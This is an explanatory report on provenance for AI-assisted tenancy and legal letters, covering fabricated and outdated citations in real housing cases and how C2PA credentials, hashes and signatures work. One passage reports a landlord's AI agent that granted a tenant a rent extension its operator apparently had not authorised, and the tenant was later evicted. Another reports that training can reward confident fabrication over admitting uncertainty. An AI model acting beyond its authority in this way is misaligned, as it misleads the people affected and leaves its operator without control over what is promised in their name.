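# Provenance standards for AI-assisted text in legal and tenancy correspondence

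## What provenance means for a letter

Provenance is a record of where something came from and what has happened to it since. Museums keep such records for paintings, and archives keep them for documents. Ordinary letters rarely needed one because readers assumed that the person named at the bottom had written the words and could answer for them. That assumption is weaker now that tenants, landlords, letting agents and lawyers use chatbots to draft letters and court papers, some of which cite law that does not exist or no longer applies.

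Several tools are meant to show where such text comes from. They include signed credentials that travel with a file (C2PA is the main format), watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, court rules on disclosing AI use, and software that checks citations. The tools do different jobs, and a person who opens a letter may want to know any of four things:

1. Who or what wrote this text?
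2. Has anyone altered it since?
3. What source supports each claim?
4. Is each claim correct today?

A claim here means one assertion of fact or law, such as "the deposit was never protected". Who wrote and altered a letter is part of its history, but a reader has to consult statutes, judgments, bank statements and deposit scheme records to find a claim's sources and check whether it is correct.

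### The example letter

On 12 October 2026 a tenant in England sends a private landlord a letter of about 260 words, which a chatbot drafted. The tenancy began in 2025 as an assured shorthold tenancy, then the usual form of private letting, and the tenant still lives in the property. The letter makes five claims:

- (a) The tenant paid a deposit of £1,200 on 3 March 2025, and the landlord never protected it.
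- (b) Section 213 of the Housing Act 2004 required the landlord to protect it within 30 days.
- (c) Section 214 of the Act allows an award of one to three times the deposit, so £1,200 to £3,600.
- (d) The High Court's 2021 judgment in *Penhallow v Marsh Lettings Ltd* obliges the court to award the maximum.
- (e) The landlord cannot serve a section 21 notice until the tenant has the deposit back.

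*Penhallow v Marsh Lettings Ltd* is fictitious. It exists only in this example, as a stand-in for the cases that chatbots invent.

To protect a deposit, a landlord must either hand it to a government-approved scheme or keep it and insure it through one. Whether this landlord did so is a question of fact, so (a) needs evidence. A bank statement can show the deposit payment. For evidence about protection, Citizens Advice's *If your landlord didn’t follow deposit rules* recommends emailing all three deposit schemes and asking each to confirm that it does not hold the deposit, or that the landlord protected it late.

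Claim (b) is right. The revised text of the *Housing Act 2004* on legislation.gov.uk, the official statutes website, sets a period of 30 days beginning with the date the landlord receives the money. If the landlord received it on the day of payment, 3 March counts as day one and the period ended on 1 April 2025. The landlord also had to give the tenant prescribed information about the scheme within the same 30 days.

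Claim (c) has the right figures, but "allows" is too weak, because a court that finds the landlord broke the rules must award at least the amount of the deposit. While the tenancy continues, the court must also order the landlord to return the deposit or pay it into a custodial scheme, which holds the money. The landlord could therefore have to hand over between £2,400 and £4,800, including the tenant's own £1,200 deposit. A landlord cannot avoid the award by protecting the deposit late, according to *Claims against landlords for non-compliance with deposit protection rules*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter.

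Claim (d) would be wrong even if the case were real. Section 214 sets a range and leaves the figure to the court. Shelter notes that the Act lists no factors for choosing it. Courts are likely to consider whether the landlord is a professional who should have known the rules, acted in bad faith or tried to put things right. One court gave most weight to the landlord's blameworthiness.

Item (e) is out of date. A section 21 notice, named after a section of the Housing Act 1988, let a landlord seek possession without giving a reason. Under the old section 215 of the 2004 Act, a landlord who had missed the 30-day limit could not give such a notice until they had returned the deposit, in full or with agreed deductions, or a court case about it had ended. Parliament has since abolished these notices. According to the government guide *Giving notice of possession to tenants before 1 May 2026*,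 private landlords have been unable to issue one since 1 May 2026, and 31 July 2026 was the last day for taking an earlier notice to court. The example uses a private landlord because the change for social housing is planned for 2027, according to the government's roadmap, *Implementing the Renters' Rights Act 2025* (2025).

Under the rule that replaced the old section 215, a landlord can now serve a notice under section 8 of the 1988 Act even while the deposit is unprotected. The notice must state a ground, such as rent arrears. The court may not order possession until the landlord has protected the deposit and supplied the prescribed information, except on two grounds that concern antisocial behaviour. Shelter's *Tenancy deposit protection* explains that late protection is enough to meet this requirement. A tenant who relies on (e) may therefore wrongly believe that the landlord cannot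 serve a valid notice.

### How a chatbot drafts

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. These pieces are called tokens and average about three quarters of an English word, so the example letter is about 350 tokens long. To draft it, the model starts from the tenant's instructions and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this for each of the letter's roughly 350 tokens.

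Some rounds leave almost no choice. After "section 213 of the Housing Act", nearly all the probability falls on "2004", whereas "I am writing to" could continue in dozens of ways.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that their output is what the model predicts to be "the most likely combination of words". The basic process of generating text does not include checking a list of judgments. But English case names follow a strict pattern of two parties, a year and a court, which a model that has processed thousands of them can easily reproduce. After "Penhallow v", many surnames and company names are plausible. The result can be a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case or law that does not exist, or whose name and reference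 do not match.

Training can add to the problem. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that next-token prediction can favour a plausible completion over an honest expression of uncertainty. Later training on human ratings can make matters worse if raters mark down "I don't know" and reward a confident reply, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025). That paper also cites an audit by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55% of the academic citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to the rate today.

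Whether a citation is invented depends on the request as well as the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any. The invented references appeared when users asked for references. The study covered academic citations, and legal letters may differ because the form itself invites citations to authorities. Still, a tenant who types "add a case that supports this" makes an invented case like *Penhallow* more likely.

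Many chatbots now search the web or a database before they answer. This helps with questions about current law, but a model can still invent or corrupt a reference while processing the search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes.

Claim (e) probably has a different origin. The old rule was good law for years, and many web pages repeated it. Shropshire Council's *Tenancy deposit protection* page, in a version from before the abolition, contained almost exactly the sentence in the letter. If a model's training text includes many pages like that and few from after May 2026, the model will be more likely to produce the outdated sentence. In that case, the chatbot has reproduced something that was correct when people wrote it, rather than invented a claim.

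### What a hash and a signature do

If the landlord suspects that someone changed the letter on its way, comparing the hashes of the sent and received files can show whether they differ. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and the same file always gives the same string. If someone changes £1,200 to £1,300, the new string looks nothing like the old one. SHA-256 is also designed so that nobody can, in practice, construct a second file with the same hash.

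A hash sent with a letter proves little by itself, since anyone who alters the letter can compute a new one. A digital signature addresses this with two linked numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer's software computes the letter's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The landlord's software computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. The test fails if even one character has changed. The signer can also obtain a certificate, in which a third party vouches that the public key belongs to a particular person or company.

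If the tenant signs the letter and the test succeeds, the landlord knows that whoever holds the tenant's key signed exactly this file. The landlord still doesn't know whether the tenant or a chatbot composed the words, and *Penhallow* remains in the file unchanged. A signature from the chatbot's provider would be better evidence of authorship, but it wouldn't help the landlord decide which claims to believe, because the same model produced the correct claim (b) and the false claim (d) in the same minute.

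An alteration can improve a letter. If the tenant shows the provider-signed draft to an adviser, who finds no trace of *Penhallow* and strikes out (d), the letter is better but the provider's signature no longer matches the file. Retyping the text or converting it to another format can also break the match without changing a word.

### Real sources, old law

A source for each claim would give the landlord something to check. The letter could easily cite the old council page or the former section 215 for (e), but neither would make the claim correct on 12 October 2026.

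Official texts carry the same risk. Legislation.gov.uk also publishes the *Housing Act 2004* as originally enacted, with a 14-day period in section 213. An amendment raised this to 30 days on 6 April 2012. A letter that demanded protection within 14 days could therefore be wrong even if it quoted genuine statutory text word for word from the government's own website.

A judgment can also become outdated. In *Tiensia v Vision Enterprises Ltd (t/a Universal Estates)* (Lord Justice Rimer, 2010), the Court of Appeal heard two appeals about these same sections, when the limit was still 14 days. It decided that a landlord could defeat the tenant's case by complying at any time before the hearing. Parliament later amended section 214 to reverse that result, as Shelter records. A landlord who cites *Tiensia* today may accurately describe a real case, but the defence is no longer available. Software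 that checks only whether a case exists would miss this.

Confirming that a claim is correct also does not show where it came from. Claim (b) is correct whether the chatbot retrieved the section, the tenant remembered it from an advice leaflet or the model produced the most probable number. A landlord who confirms (b) has learned nothing about who wrote the letter and has no more reason than before to accept (a).

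Describing something as "correct today" also requires giving a date. The notice on the revised deposit chapter covers changes in force up to 20 May 2026, nearly five months before the tenant's letter, so a careful reader would want to check for later amendments.

### From letter to court

Different bodies handle different housing disputes in England. The First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) hears disputes about rent increases, leasehold service charges, rent repayment orders and other matters listed in the government's guide *Solve a residential property dispute*. Deposit cases under section 214 go to the county court. A new ombudsman for private renting is planned, but the government does not expect to require landlords to join until 2028.

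No special protocol covers deposit cases, so the tenant's letter before a claim falls under the general rules in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on conduct before court action. The tenant should set out the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts, what they want and how any sum is calculated. The landlord should reply within a reasonable time, which is 14 days in a straightforward case, so by 26 October. The reply should state which parts the landlord disputes and why, and both sides should disclose key documents. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in such a letter may face proceedings for contempt of court. A tenant who repeats an invented court case in good faith has not knowingly made a false statement, and the *Practice Direction* does not require the sender to show that anyone checked the law.

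If the landlord does not settle, the tenant fills in form N208, attaches the evidence and pays a fee, which is £377 according to Shelter's *Make a tenancy deposit compensation claim*. The court sends the landlord a copy of the claim. The landlord can pay, make an offer or defend the case, and may counterclaim for unpaid rent or damage. If the case still does not settle, it goes to a hearing, where a judge decides on the evidence. The tenant may appear without a lawyer.

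An unchecked letter can do most harm in the many disputes that never get that far. Shelter notes that a landlord may settle soon after the letter arrives to avoid legal costs. A landlord who believes (d) might pay the full £3,600 before any judge or lawyer has looked for *Penhallow*. The mistake can also hurt the tenant. A tenant who thinks the maximum is guaranteed may refuse a reasonable offer, and a court can then order them to pay some of the landlord's costs.

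## AI-drafted letters in housing disputes

The most detailed evidence of errors in AI-drafted text comes from disputes that reached a judge, who had to set out what a party cited and why it was wrong. Nobody writes such an account of a private letter, so information about them comes mostly from the landlords, agents and advisers who read them.

### Cases that reached a judge

In *Victoria Place Flats v Assethold* (First-tier Tribunal, 2025), leaseholders in Poole had used a statutory right to take over the management of their building from the freeholder, Assethold. Assethold continued to insure the building and bill them for it, including £473.27 per flat in 2024. Once leaseholders use this right, their own company becomes responsible for insurance. The freeholder may still take out a policy, but only at its own expense.

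A representative from Assethold's managing agent filed a response that relied on three decisions. All three are real, but Judge Gethin found that none of them helped Assethold. The first, the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Qdime*, concerned a management company that was a party to the lease, and nobody had used the statutory right. The second, a Supreme Court decision, dealt with a failure to serve a notice. The response gave the wrong reference for the third, *Gala Unity*, and the Supreme Court had since overturned the approach taken in that case.

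To find out why anyone would cite *Qdime*, the judge typed a question about landlords' insurance rights into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Copilot called *Qdime* a key case, summarised it wrongly in the landlord's favour and gave it a Court of Appeal reference that belongs to a case about care proceedings. When the judge added a question mark, Copilot gave the correct Upper Tribunal reference. A later attempt produced another false one. The response closely resembled Copilot's first answer, so the judge inferred that the representative had used AI and had not read *Qdime*. The judge mentions no admission.

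The tribunal decided that the leaseholders owed none of the disputed charges and ordered Assethold to refund £337 in fees. The judge also raised concerns with the regional judge about how the case was conducted. Copilot produced fake citations in a test the judge ran, and these were never in the filing. Later accounts have misreported this, including News On the Block's *Can I use ChatGPT (or any other AI) to represent me* (2026), which says that the freeholder's side relied on them.

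The landlord Your Home Partners went to a Scottish sheriff court to recover £5,000 in rent arrears from former tenants. The claim belonged in the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland, which has had exclusive jurisdiction over almost all tenancy disputes since 2017, as Elder and Campbell explain in *AI and Landlords*. The landlord argued that the tribunal's role ended with the tenancy, and cited two tribunal decisions. It also lodged extracts from a "Small Claims (Scotland) Rules – Section 41a" and an "Interest on Debts (Scotland) Act 1985", but neither the rule nor the Act exists, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff rejects AI-derived submissions in rent arrears claim by party litigant*.

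*AI in Litigation and Contempt of Court* (Muir and Sewell, 2026) describes a landlord's claim that a sheriff rejected at the outset. The sheriff held a hearing only because the landlord insisted that authorities supported its case. At the hearing the landlord accepted that the references came from AI and stopped relying on them. The sheriff found "a degree of recklessness" but no contempt of court, because the landlord had acted in good faith. He dismissed the claim, so the landlord would have to start again in the tribunal.

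At least one of the two tribunal decisions was real, although the tribunal had told the sheriff's staff that it had no case with that reference. Mitchell Skilling, writing for the Law Society of Scotland, traced the decision to a 2019 application to recover possession of a property. It rejected the application because the applicant had not supplied enough information, and did not help the landlord.

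A tenant in Colorado complained that his carpet was stained with cat urine, sued his landlords when they did not replace it, lost, and appealed without a lawyer. His brief mixed genuine citations with eight invented cases, according to the court's opinion in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* (Lipinsky, 2024). The judges could not find the eight cases and ordered him to produce copies or explain himself. He admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the brief, and he apologised. The landlords' lawyers answered the brief without alerting the court to the false citations.

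The court imposed no penalty, partly because of the apology and partly because no Colorado appeal court had dealt with the question before, but it refused to let the tenant file a corrected brief. He lost the appeal mainly because it relied on an allegation missing from his original complaint, that allergies had kept him out of his bedroom. Genuine citations would not have fixed that omission.

Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026), a blog post by the housing solicitor Giles Peaker, collects five tribunal decisions from the second half of 2025. One is *Victoria Place*. These are the other four:

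| Decision | Who cited the material | What was wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Napier House v Assethold*, July | Freeholder | Ten citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point; one led to a case about Parole Board hearings | Tribunal dismissed the appeal |
| *Holloway v Beckles*, August | Leaseholders without a lawyer | Three cases that did not exist | Tribunal ordered them to pay costs and held their carelessness against their credibility |
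| *133 Blackstock Road v Assethold*, November | Freeholder | *Qdime* again, a false reference for *Gala Unity*, and other cases that did not support the point | Tribunal barred the freeholder from taking further part |
| *Oxford Hotel Investments v Great Yarmouth*, November | Director of the company that appealed | A made-up quotation from a real decision | No further steps apparent |

The costs order in *Holloway* was for £750, according to News On the Block.

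Peaker is surprised that the errors came mostly from landlords rather than leaseholders. Three of the five cases involve the same freeholder, Assethold, so they are weak evidence about landlords in general. He also thinks tribunals are reacting more severely over time. *Blackstock Road* fits that view, although the tribunal barred Assethold for ignoring an order to explain its citations. The hotel company's director, however, seems to have faced no consequence in the same month.

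*Gala Unity* is a real decision, and the judge in *Victoria Place* had found it under its correct reference, but the judge in *Blackstock Road* described it as an authority that apparently does not exist. So in both England and Scotland, a wrong or hard-to-trace reference has made a real decision look invented.

In Scotland, a self-represented owner cited fictitious cases in a dispute with a property manager over insurance costs and lost the appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited*.

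### Letters and notices outside court

In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, Bouzekrai (2026), a law student, describes a tenant who came to the University of Sussex's housing clinic with nine legal grounds against her landlord, including late deposit protection, missing safety certificates, removed furniture and noise. Bouzekrai could see AI's influence in how the tenant presented the grounds. The problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was "subtly but significantly off", and only the deposit claim remained feasible.

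Members of the letting agents' trade body Propertymark told Property Reporter that tenants were sending many AI-drafted complaints, which were long and well structured and made many separate points, some of them groundless (*AI complaints are stretching letting agents as spurious claims increase*, 2026). Greg Tsuman, a past president of Propertymark's lettings arm, said his company now passes such complaints from the local office to a department head and then to a compliance team. Staff use AI to summarise the longer complaints but write the replies themselves.

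Landlords make mistakes with AI too. In Massachusetts, a landlord normally has to serve a notice to quit before starting an eviction case. Rau reports in *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions* that Peter Shapiro, a mediator who also advises landlords, says he now regularly sees notices made with ChatGPT that lack legally required information. Another typical mistake is to serve a notice in the middle of a month and give the tenant 30 days to leave. A judge may make the landlord start again, which can cost thousands of dollars. Rau writes for MassLandlords, an association that offers its members its own notices and so has a reason to warn against ones made with AI. Still, anyone can compare a notice with the statute, which makes Rau's account easier to test than most.

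Rau also describes a 2026 eviction case in Connecticut in which the landlord's lawyers filed a brief containing AI errors. Yale law students working on the tenant's side found the errors. The lawyers said that AI had changed the text while they were using it to organise and format the brief, and that they had not noticed the changes.

### Kinds of failure

These cases and letters show at least five kinds of failure, and a reader needs a different check for each.

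Invented authority is the best-known problem. Examples are *Penhallow* in the example letter, the eight Colorado cases and the Scottish "Interest on Debts" Act. A search will usually expose an invented authority, but a failed search does not prove that the authority is invented, because judges or court staff have been unable to find two decisions that were real.

Some letters rely on outdated law, as in claim (e), and searching for the source won't reveal this. Shepperson (2026), in *How Should Landlords Respond to AI-Generated Tenant Complaints?*, gives the example of a tenant who says a landlord cannot seek possession without having served the "How to Rent" booklet, which the government has withdrawn. Propertymark's members have also received complaints based on the Renters (Reform) Bill, which never became law because it fell when the 2024 election was called. Landlords can get outdated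 answers too. Shepperson, a lawyer who runs an advice service for landlords, said in LandlordZONE's *Landlords using AI cause tribunal hearing headaches* that she had received a confident answer from AI that rent review increases were still allowed after 1 May.

Current law can also be wrong for the case in hand, as *Qdime* was in *Victoria Place*. Shepperson lists several versions that a landlord might see:

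- The landlord must fix damp within 48 hours under Awaab's Law. These rules do not currently apply to ordinary private landlords, who have other repairing duties.
- The tenant never received a gas safety certificate and so has a defence to possession under ground 1. The landlord does have to supply the certificate if the property has gas, but failing to do so is not in itself a defence under that ground.
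- The landlord had no licence, so the tenant automatically gets back two years' rent. A tribunal can order repayment, but the tenant must apply and the tribunal decides the amount.

Each of these is close to a real duty, which makes the mistakes harder to spot than *Penhallow*. A landlord who finds the error and throws the letter away may still be obliged to repair a damp flat.

A party can be right about a debt and still lose by taking the dispute to the wrong forum, as Your Home Partners did. The example tenant would make the same mistake by threatening to take the deposit claim to the First-tier Tribunal instead of the county court.

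Inflated volume is a problem with the letter as a whole. Even if every point is arguable, the reader still has to work through all of them to find the one that matters. At the Sussex clinic, the reader had to go through nine grounds to reach a single deposit claim.

Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government’s flagship rent policy won’t survive contact with AI*, expects volume to become a problem for official bodies too. A tenant in England can pay £47 to have a tribunal review a proposed rent increase, and doesn't have to pay the increase during the wait, which averages more than four months. Loosemore argues that tenants would gain from applying even with a weak case, but that the effort of gathering evidence and filling in forms stops them. AI removes most of that effort. He puts the share of tenants who currently challenge an increase at about 0.1%. A caption in his article shows that this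 figure is an estimate by the chatbot Claude, though his argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

The Massachusetts notices don't fit well into any of the five groups. Their main fault is missing wording, and every statement in such a notice could be correct.

### What tenants gain

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* that a London tenant used AI this year to challenge a rent increase of £17.92 a month. He looked up similar flats on a property website, then had AI draft the paperwork and compile the evidence. The tribunal rejected the increase, found that he was already paying too much, and cut his rent by roughly £210 (about $279) a month. This is a single success that made the news. The dispute also concerned market rents, where evidence of what similar flats cost matters more than case law, so an invented judgment was less of a danger.

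Many tenants have no better source of help than a chatbot. Bouzekrai cites Law Society data indicating that 44% of people in the UK have no local provider of housing advice, while landlords routinely have solicitors and agents. A chatbot can tell a tenant about the deposit deadline in claim (b) within seconds. Bouzekrai cautions, however, that a client with nine grounds needs someone to tell her which could succeed, and the AI had not done that.

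*AI in complaints*, Ombudsman Western Australia's guidance for public agencies, notes that AI tools also help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, which helps agencies understand it. In advice for landlords, Shepperson accepts that most AI-drafted letters start from a real grievance, since a tenant must have been unhappy about something to ask a chatbot for help. Shepperson tells landlords to fix any genuine safety or repair problem before the legal argument is settled.

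### How strong the evidence is

The trade reports show that faulty AI letters exist and take time to answer. None gives the number of AI-drafted letters an agent received or the share that contained errors, so the reports do not show how common faulty letters are. Running tallies do at least exist for court filings.

The people reporting also have a stake in the matter. Letting agents are describing complaints about themselves, and a spurious complaint can look similar to an unwelcome one to the recipient. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) covers a test in which three chatbots gave different guidance on costs, tenancy rules and safety checks. An estate agency ran the test, and agencies sell the expertise that a free chatbot might replace.

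Recipients can usually only guess that AI wrote a letter. Shepperson's signs of AI drafting are a sudden change in style, long legal arguments and confident citations of obscure law. A short, accurate letter drafted with AI shows none of these, so it goes uncounted, and the letters people notice will look worse than the average AI-drafted letter. But a landlord who believes a false claim and pays has no reason to report it, which creates a bias in the other direction.

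Complaint figures don't show how much AI has contributed to housing disputes. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. The ombudsman named AI as one cause, along with housing reform and greater awareness of rights, but did not separate their effects. It had earlier reported a 58% year-on-year rise for the four months to February 2026, which it linked to tenants learning about their rights under the new Act (Property118, *Renters' Rights Act is already driving a surge in tenant complaints*). For social housing, Blakeway's *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services exposed* mentions a sharp increase in referrals and "hearing" that residents may be using AI, though the remark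 about AI is hearsay.

The closest thing to a count of AI-drafted letters comes from outside housing. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* found that, in a small sample of its cases, up to a third of people's responses to its initial assessments seemed to be written by AI or with a lot of help from it. Some were useful, and others took caseworkers significant time to verify. The service also judged AI use by how the responses looked, and people in financial disputes may write differently from people in housing disputes.

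### What a false statement costs each side

The first problem for a landlord is the time it takes to reply. A chatbot can write a four-page letter in under a minute, but Shepperson's plan for answering one has eight steps, including listing every allegation, finding the relevant documents, inspecting the property where necessary, checking the law and replying to each complaint separately. An agency can give this work to a compliance team, but a landlord with one or two properties may be unable to afford a solicitor. Shepperson also warns that a landlord's own chatbot is as likely to be wrong as the tenant's.

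An invented citation can undermine a tenant's valid claim. In the example letter, (a) to (c) make a strong case if the facts are as stated. But a landlord who looks up *Penhallow*, the invented judgment, and finds nothing may decide that the whole letter is nonsense and ignore it, leaving the tenant to pay a court fee for what a shorter letter might have won. The invented judgment may also count against the tenant at a hearing. In *Holloway*, the leaseholders' carelessness with citations damaged the credibility of their evidence. Bouzekrai adds that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a solicitor, so they could in theory become evidence.

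The harm can be much greater when the false statement comes from the landlord's side. *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) describes a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent and received an email from her leasing office agreeing that she could pay on 30 November. Days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord's AI agent had written the email, and the landlord says it did not know the agent had granted the extension. The agent's messages normally carry a label identifying them as AI-generated, but these did not. The tenant has since lost her home and gone to court to try to reverse the eviction. The email cited no false law that she could have checked, and only the landlord could have told her that the promise was not genuine.

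Courts catch some errors because judges have to rely on the authorities cited to them and give reasons. In Colorado the judges searched for the cases, and in Scotland the sheriff's staff contacted the tribunal. A private letter goes only to the other party, and no court or public office has to read it unless somebody later brings a claim or complaint. The tribunal in *Holloway* could make the leaseholders pay for the extra work their fake cases caused at the hearing, but a landlord who spends a weekend on an invented case and then settles has no hearing at which to ask for payment.

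Tsuman wants The Property Ombudsman's rules to require people to disclose AI use in complaints. The ombudsman, Lesley Horton, has refused, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. Horton said the codes set standards for agents, not consumers, and that legitimate complaints should not face unnecessary barriers. A declaration would give an agent a reason to check a letter more carefully, but the agent would still have to work out which claims were wrong.

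## Signed credentials attached to text and documents

A declaration of AI use, which Tsuman wanted The Property Ombudsman to require, depends on the sender remembering to make it and telling the truth. With a signed credential, the drafting software would attach a record of its involvement. The landlord could then check whether anyone had altered the letter or the record.

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials, or manifests in its technical documents. It reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. It describes using the credentials for photos, videos and other media, and has only recently added methods for plain text.

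### Making the record

Suppose the chatbot's provider signs the example letter and gives it to the tenant as a PDF. The provider's software would work roughly as follows:

1. It writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. One might be that a generative model created the text on 12 October 2026, and another might name the product.
2. It computes a hash of the letter and stores that as a further assertion. This ties the record to one particular file.
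3. It writes the C2PA claim, a short document that lists every assertion together with that assertion's own hash.
4. It signs the C2PA claim with the provider's private key and adds the provider's certificate. It can also add a time-stamp from an independent service, as evidence that the signature existed by a certain time.
5. It packs all of this into one block of data and places the block in the file.

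The signature directly covers only the C2PA claim. If someone changed the date in an assertion, the signature would still match the claim, but the assertion would no longer match its hash listed in the claim. If they also updated that hash, the signature would no longer match the claim.

A C2PA claim also separates assertions that the signer's software created from those it gathered elsewhere. If the tenant typed a name into the chatbot, the provider could include it as gathered information without vouching for it.

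In step 2, the record sits inside the file whose hash it contains, so the software leaves the record's own bytes out of the calculation and lists the bytes it skipped. In an example in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960. The record's final size may not be known at the start, so the software can reserve more space than the record needs and fill the rest with zeros.

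### Checking the record

The landlord would need a validator, which is software that checks the record. The validator finds the most recent record in the file and tests the signature on the C2PA claim. It then checks the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Next it hashes each assertion and compares the result with the list. Finally it hashes the letter itself, leaving out the same bytes as before.

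A record can pass all of these tests and still come from an impostor, because anyone can create a key and a certificate in a well-known charity's name and use them to sign a letter. C2PA (2025) therefore distinguishes valid records from trusted ones. A record is valid if its parts fit together and match the file. A valid record is also trusted if its certificate traces back to an authority on a list that the validator accepts. The certificates use X.509, the format that secure websites use, because C2PA prefers existing standards to new ones.

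C2PA's trust model mainly concerns the hardware or software that made the record. A trusted record on the example letter would therefore identify the chatbot product, and the landlord would have to establish the tenant's identity another way. A separate specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group lets a record include a person's or organisation's identity. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA Rust library*, a free toolkit for developers, supports that specification. The library is still in beta and implements only part of the C2PA specification.

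The standard also covers edits. If an adviser strikes out claim (d) in a program that supports C2PA, the program can write a second record that lists the edit and includes the first record as an "ingredient". The landlord could then see that a chatbot produced a draft and that someone changed it later. This only works if the adviser's software supports C2PA and has its own certificate. Otherwise, the landlord sees a failed check and cannot tell whether an adviser or a forger made the change.

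### PDF and Word files

In a PDF, the record is stored as an embedded file, with a label that validators use to identify it. The hash covers the rest of the PDF's bytes, including fonts and layout as well as text, so it will no longer match if someone adds a comment or compresses the file, even if the letter's wording stays the same.

A Word document is a ZIP archive containing smaller compressed files. Under version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software hashes each of these files separately, along with the archive's table of contents so that nobody can add a file unnoticed. It stores the C2PA record in a folder in the archive. Word's built-in digital signatures cannot sign the table of contents, so anyone who wants both a Word signature and a C2PA record must apply the signature first. Saving the document again in Word would normally rewrite the archive and invalidate the record.

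### Hiding a record in plain text

Plain text, such as a text message or the contents of a clipboard, is only a sequence of characters. It has no separate place for an embedded file, so C2PA's method hides the record among the characters.

The method encodes the record as variation selectors, a set of 256 characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. A selector has no visible shape of its own. It normally follows another character and specifies a particular form of it, such as a colour emoji instead of a black-and-white symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the record can become one selector.

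Byte values from 0 to 15 become the selectors U+FE00 to U+FE0F, and values from 16 to 255 become U+E0100 to U+E01EF. For example, the hidden block opens with a marker whose first letter is C, which computers store as 67, so it becomes U+E0133. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the block at the end of the text, after one other invisible character. Within the block, the marker and a version number come before the record.

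The effect on the letter's size is easy to work out. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, the first 16 selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common, the average is:

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) ÷ 256 = 3.94 bytes per selector

A 10,000-byte record, a size assumed here for illustration, would add 10,000 invisible characters, or about 39 kB. The example letter has about 1,500 visible characters, so about 87% of the characters in the signed version would be invisible. The 4,213-byte record in the specification's example would add about 17 kB. A modern computer can easily handle either size, but the extra characters can matter when the tenant pastes the letter somewhere with a character limit.

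Before hashing the text, the software removes the hidden block and converts the remaining characters to a standard form. This is necessary because some characters have more than one encoding. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by an accent, and copying may switch between the two. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another code library for the same method, the conversion is included because text may pass through a clipboard. The conversion does not undo other changes, such as the replacement of straight quotation marks with curly ones.

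The method moved from Appendix A.7 in version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, to Appendix A.8 in version 2.4, the latest version these libraries implement. Appendix A.7 now covers web pages, and A.9 covers structured text such as source code, where a comment can hold the record or a link to it.

According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves the hidden-character method for cases where no other way of embedding is feasible. A tenant who can attach a PDF has a feasible alternative. Another option is to keep the record outside the letter, in an online store that C2PA calls a manifest repository. C2PA's implementation guidance mentions text as a format for which this is useful. This keeps hidden characters out of the letter, but the landlord needs a way to find the right record from the text, such as a printed link or, in principle, a watermark in the choice of words.

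### The dispute with the Unicode Consortium

Some members of the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the character standard, objected to this use of variation selectors. Eight days after the date of version 2.3, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the consortium's technical committee in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA's method does not conform to the Unicode Standard. The characters are valid, they wrote, but C2PA's long runs of selectors violate the standard's requirements for variation sequences.

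Their paper also contains points in C2PA's favour. The chapter with those requirements does not explicitly mention conformance. The committee usually objects to invisible markup partly because it can disrupt searching and the display of letters, but they accepted that C2PA's design was unlikely to do either. They suggested that the EU's new duty to mark AI-generated text might explain the urgency. They made no specific recommendation but asked whether the two organisations should have a formal relationship.

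At its previous meeting, the committee had considered a similar proposal for two control characters that would label AI text, and generally agreed that such information belongs in higher-level markup. Unicode had deprecated or abandoned several earlier schemes of this sort, including invisible tags that marked a text's language.

On 21 January the committee discussed C2PA's method at length. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) list the issues as fragility, security and conformance, but do not give the arguments on each. Participants also observed that text with embedded metadata is inherently structured data, which undermines the idea that the letter remains plain text. They acknowledged defects in the Unicode Standard's wording. The committee agreed to recommend that the consortium's officers establish a liaison with C2PA, with Leonard Rosenthol as liaison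 officer.

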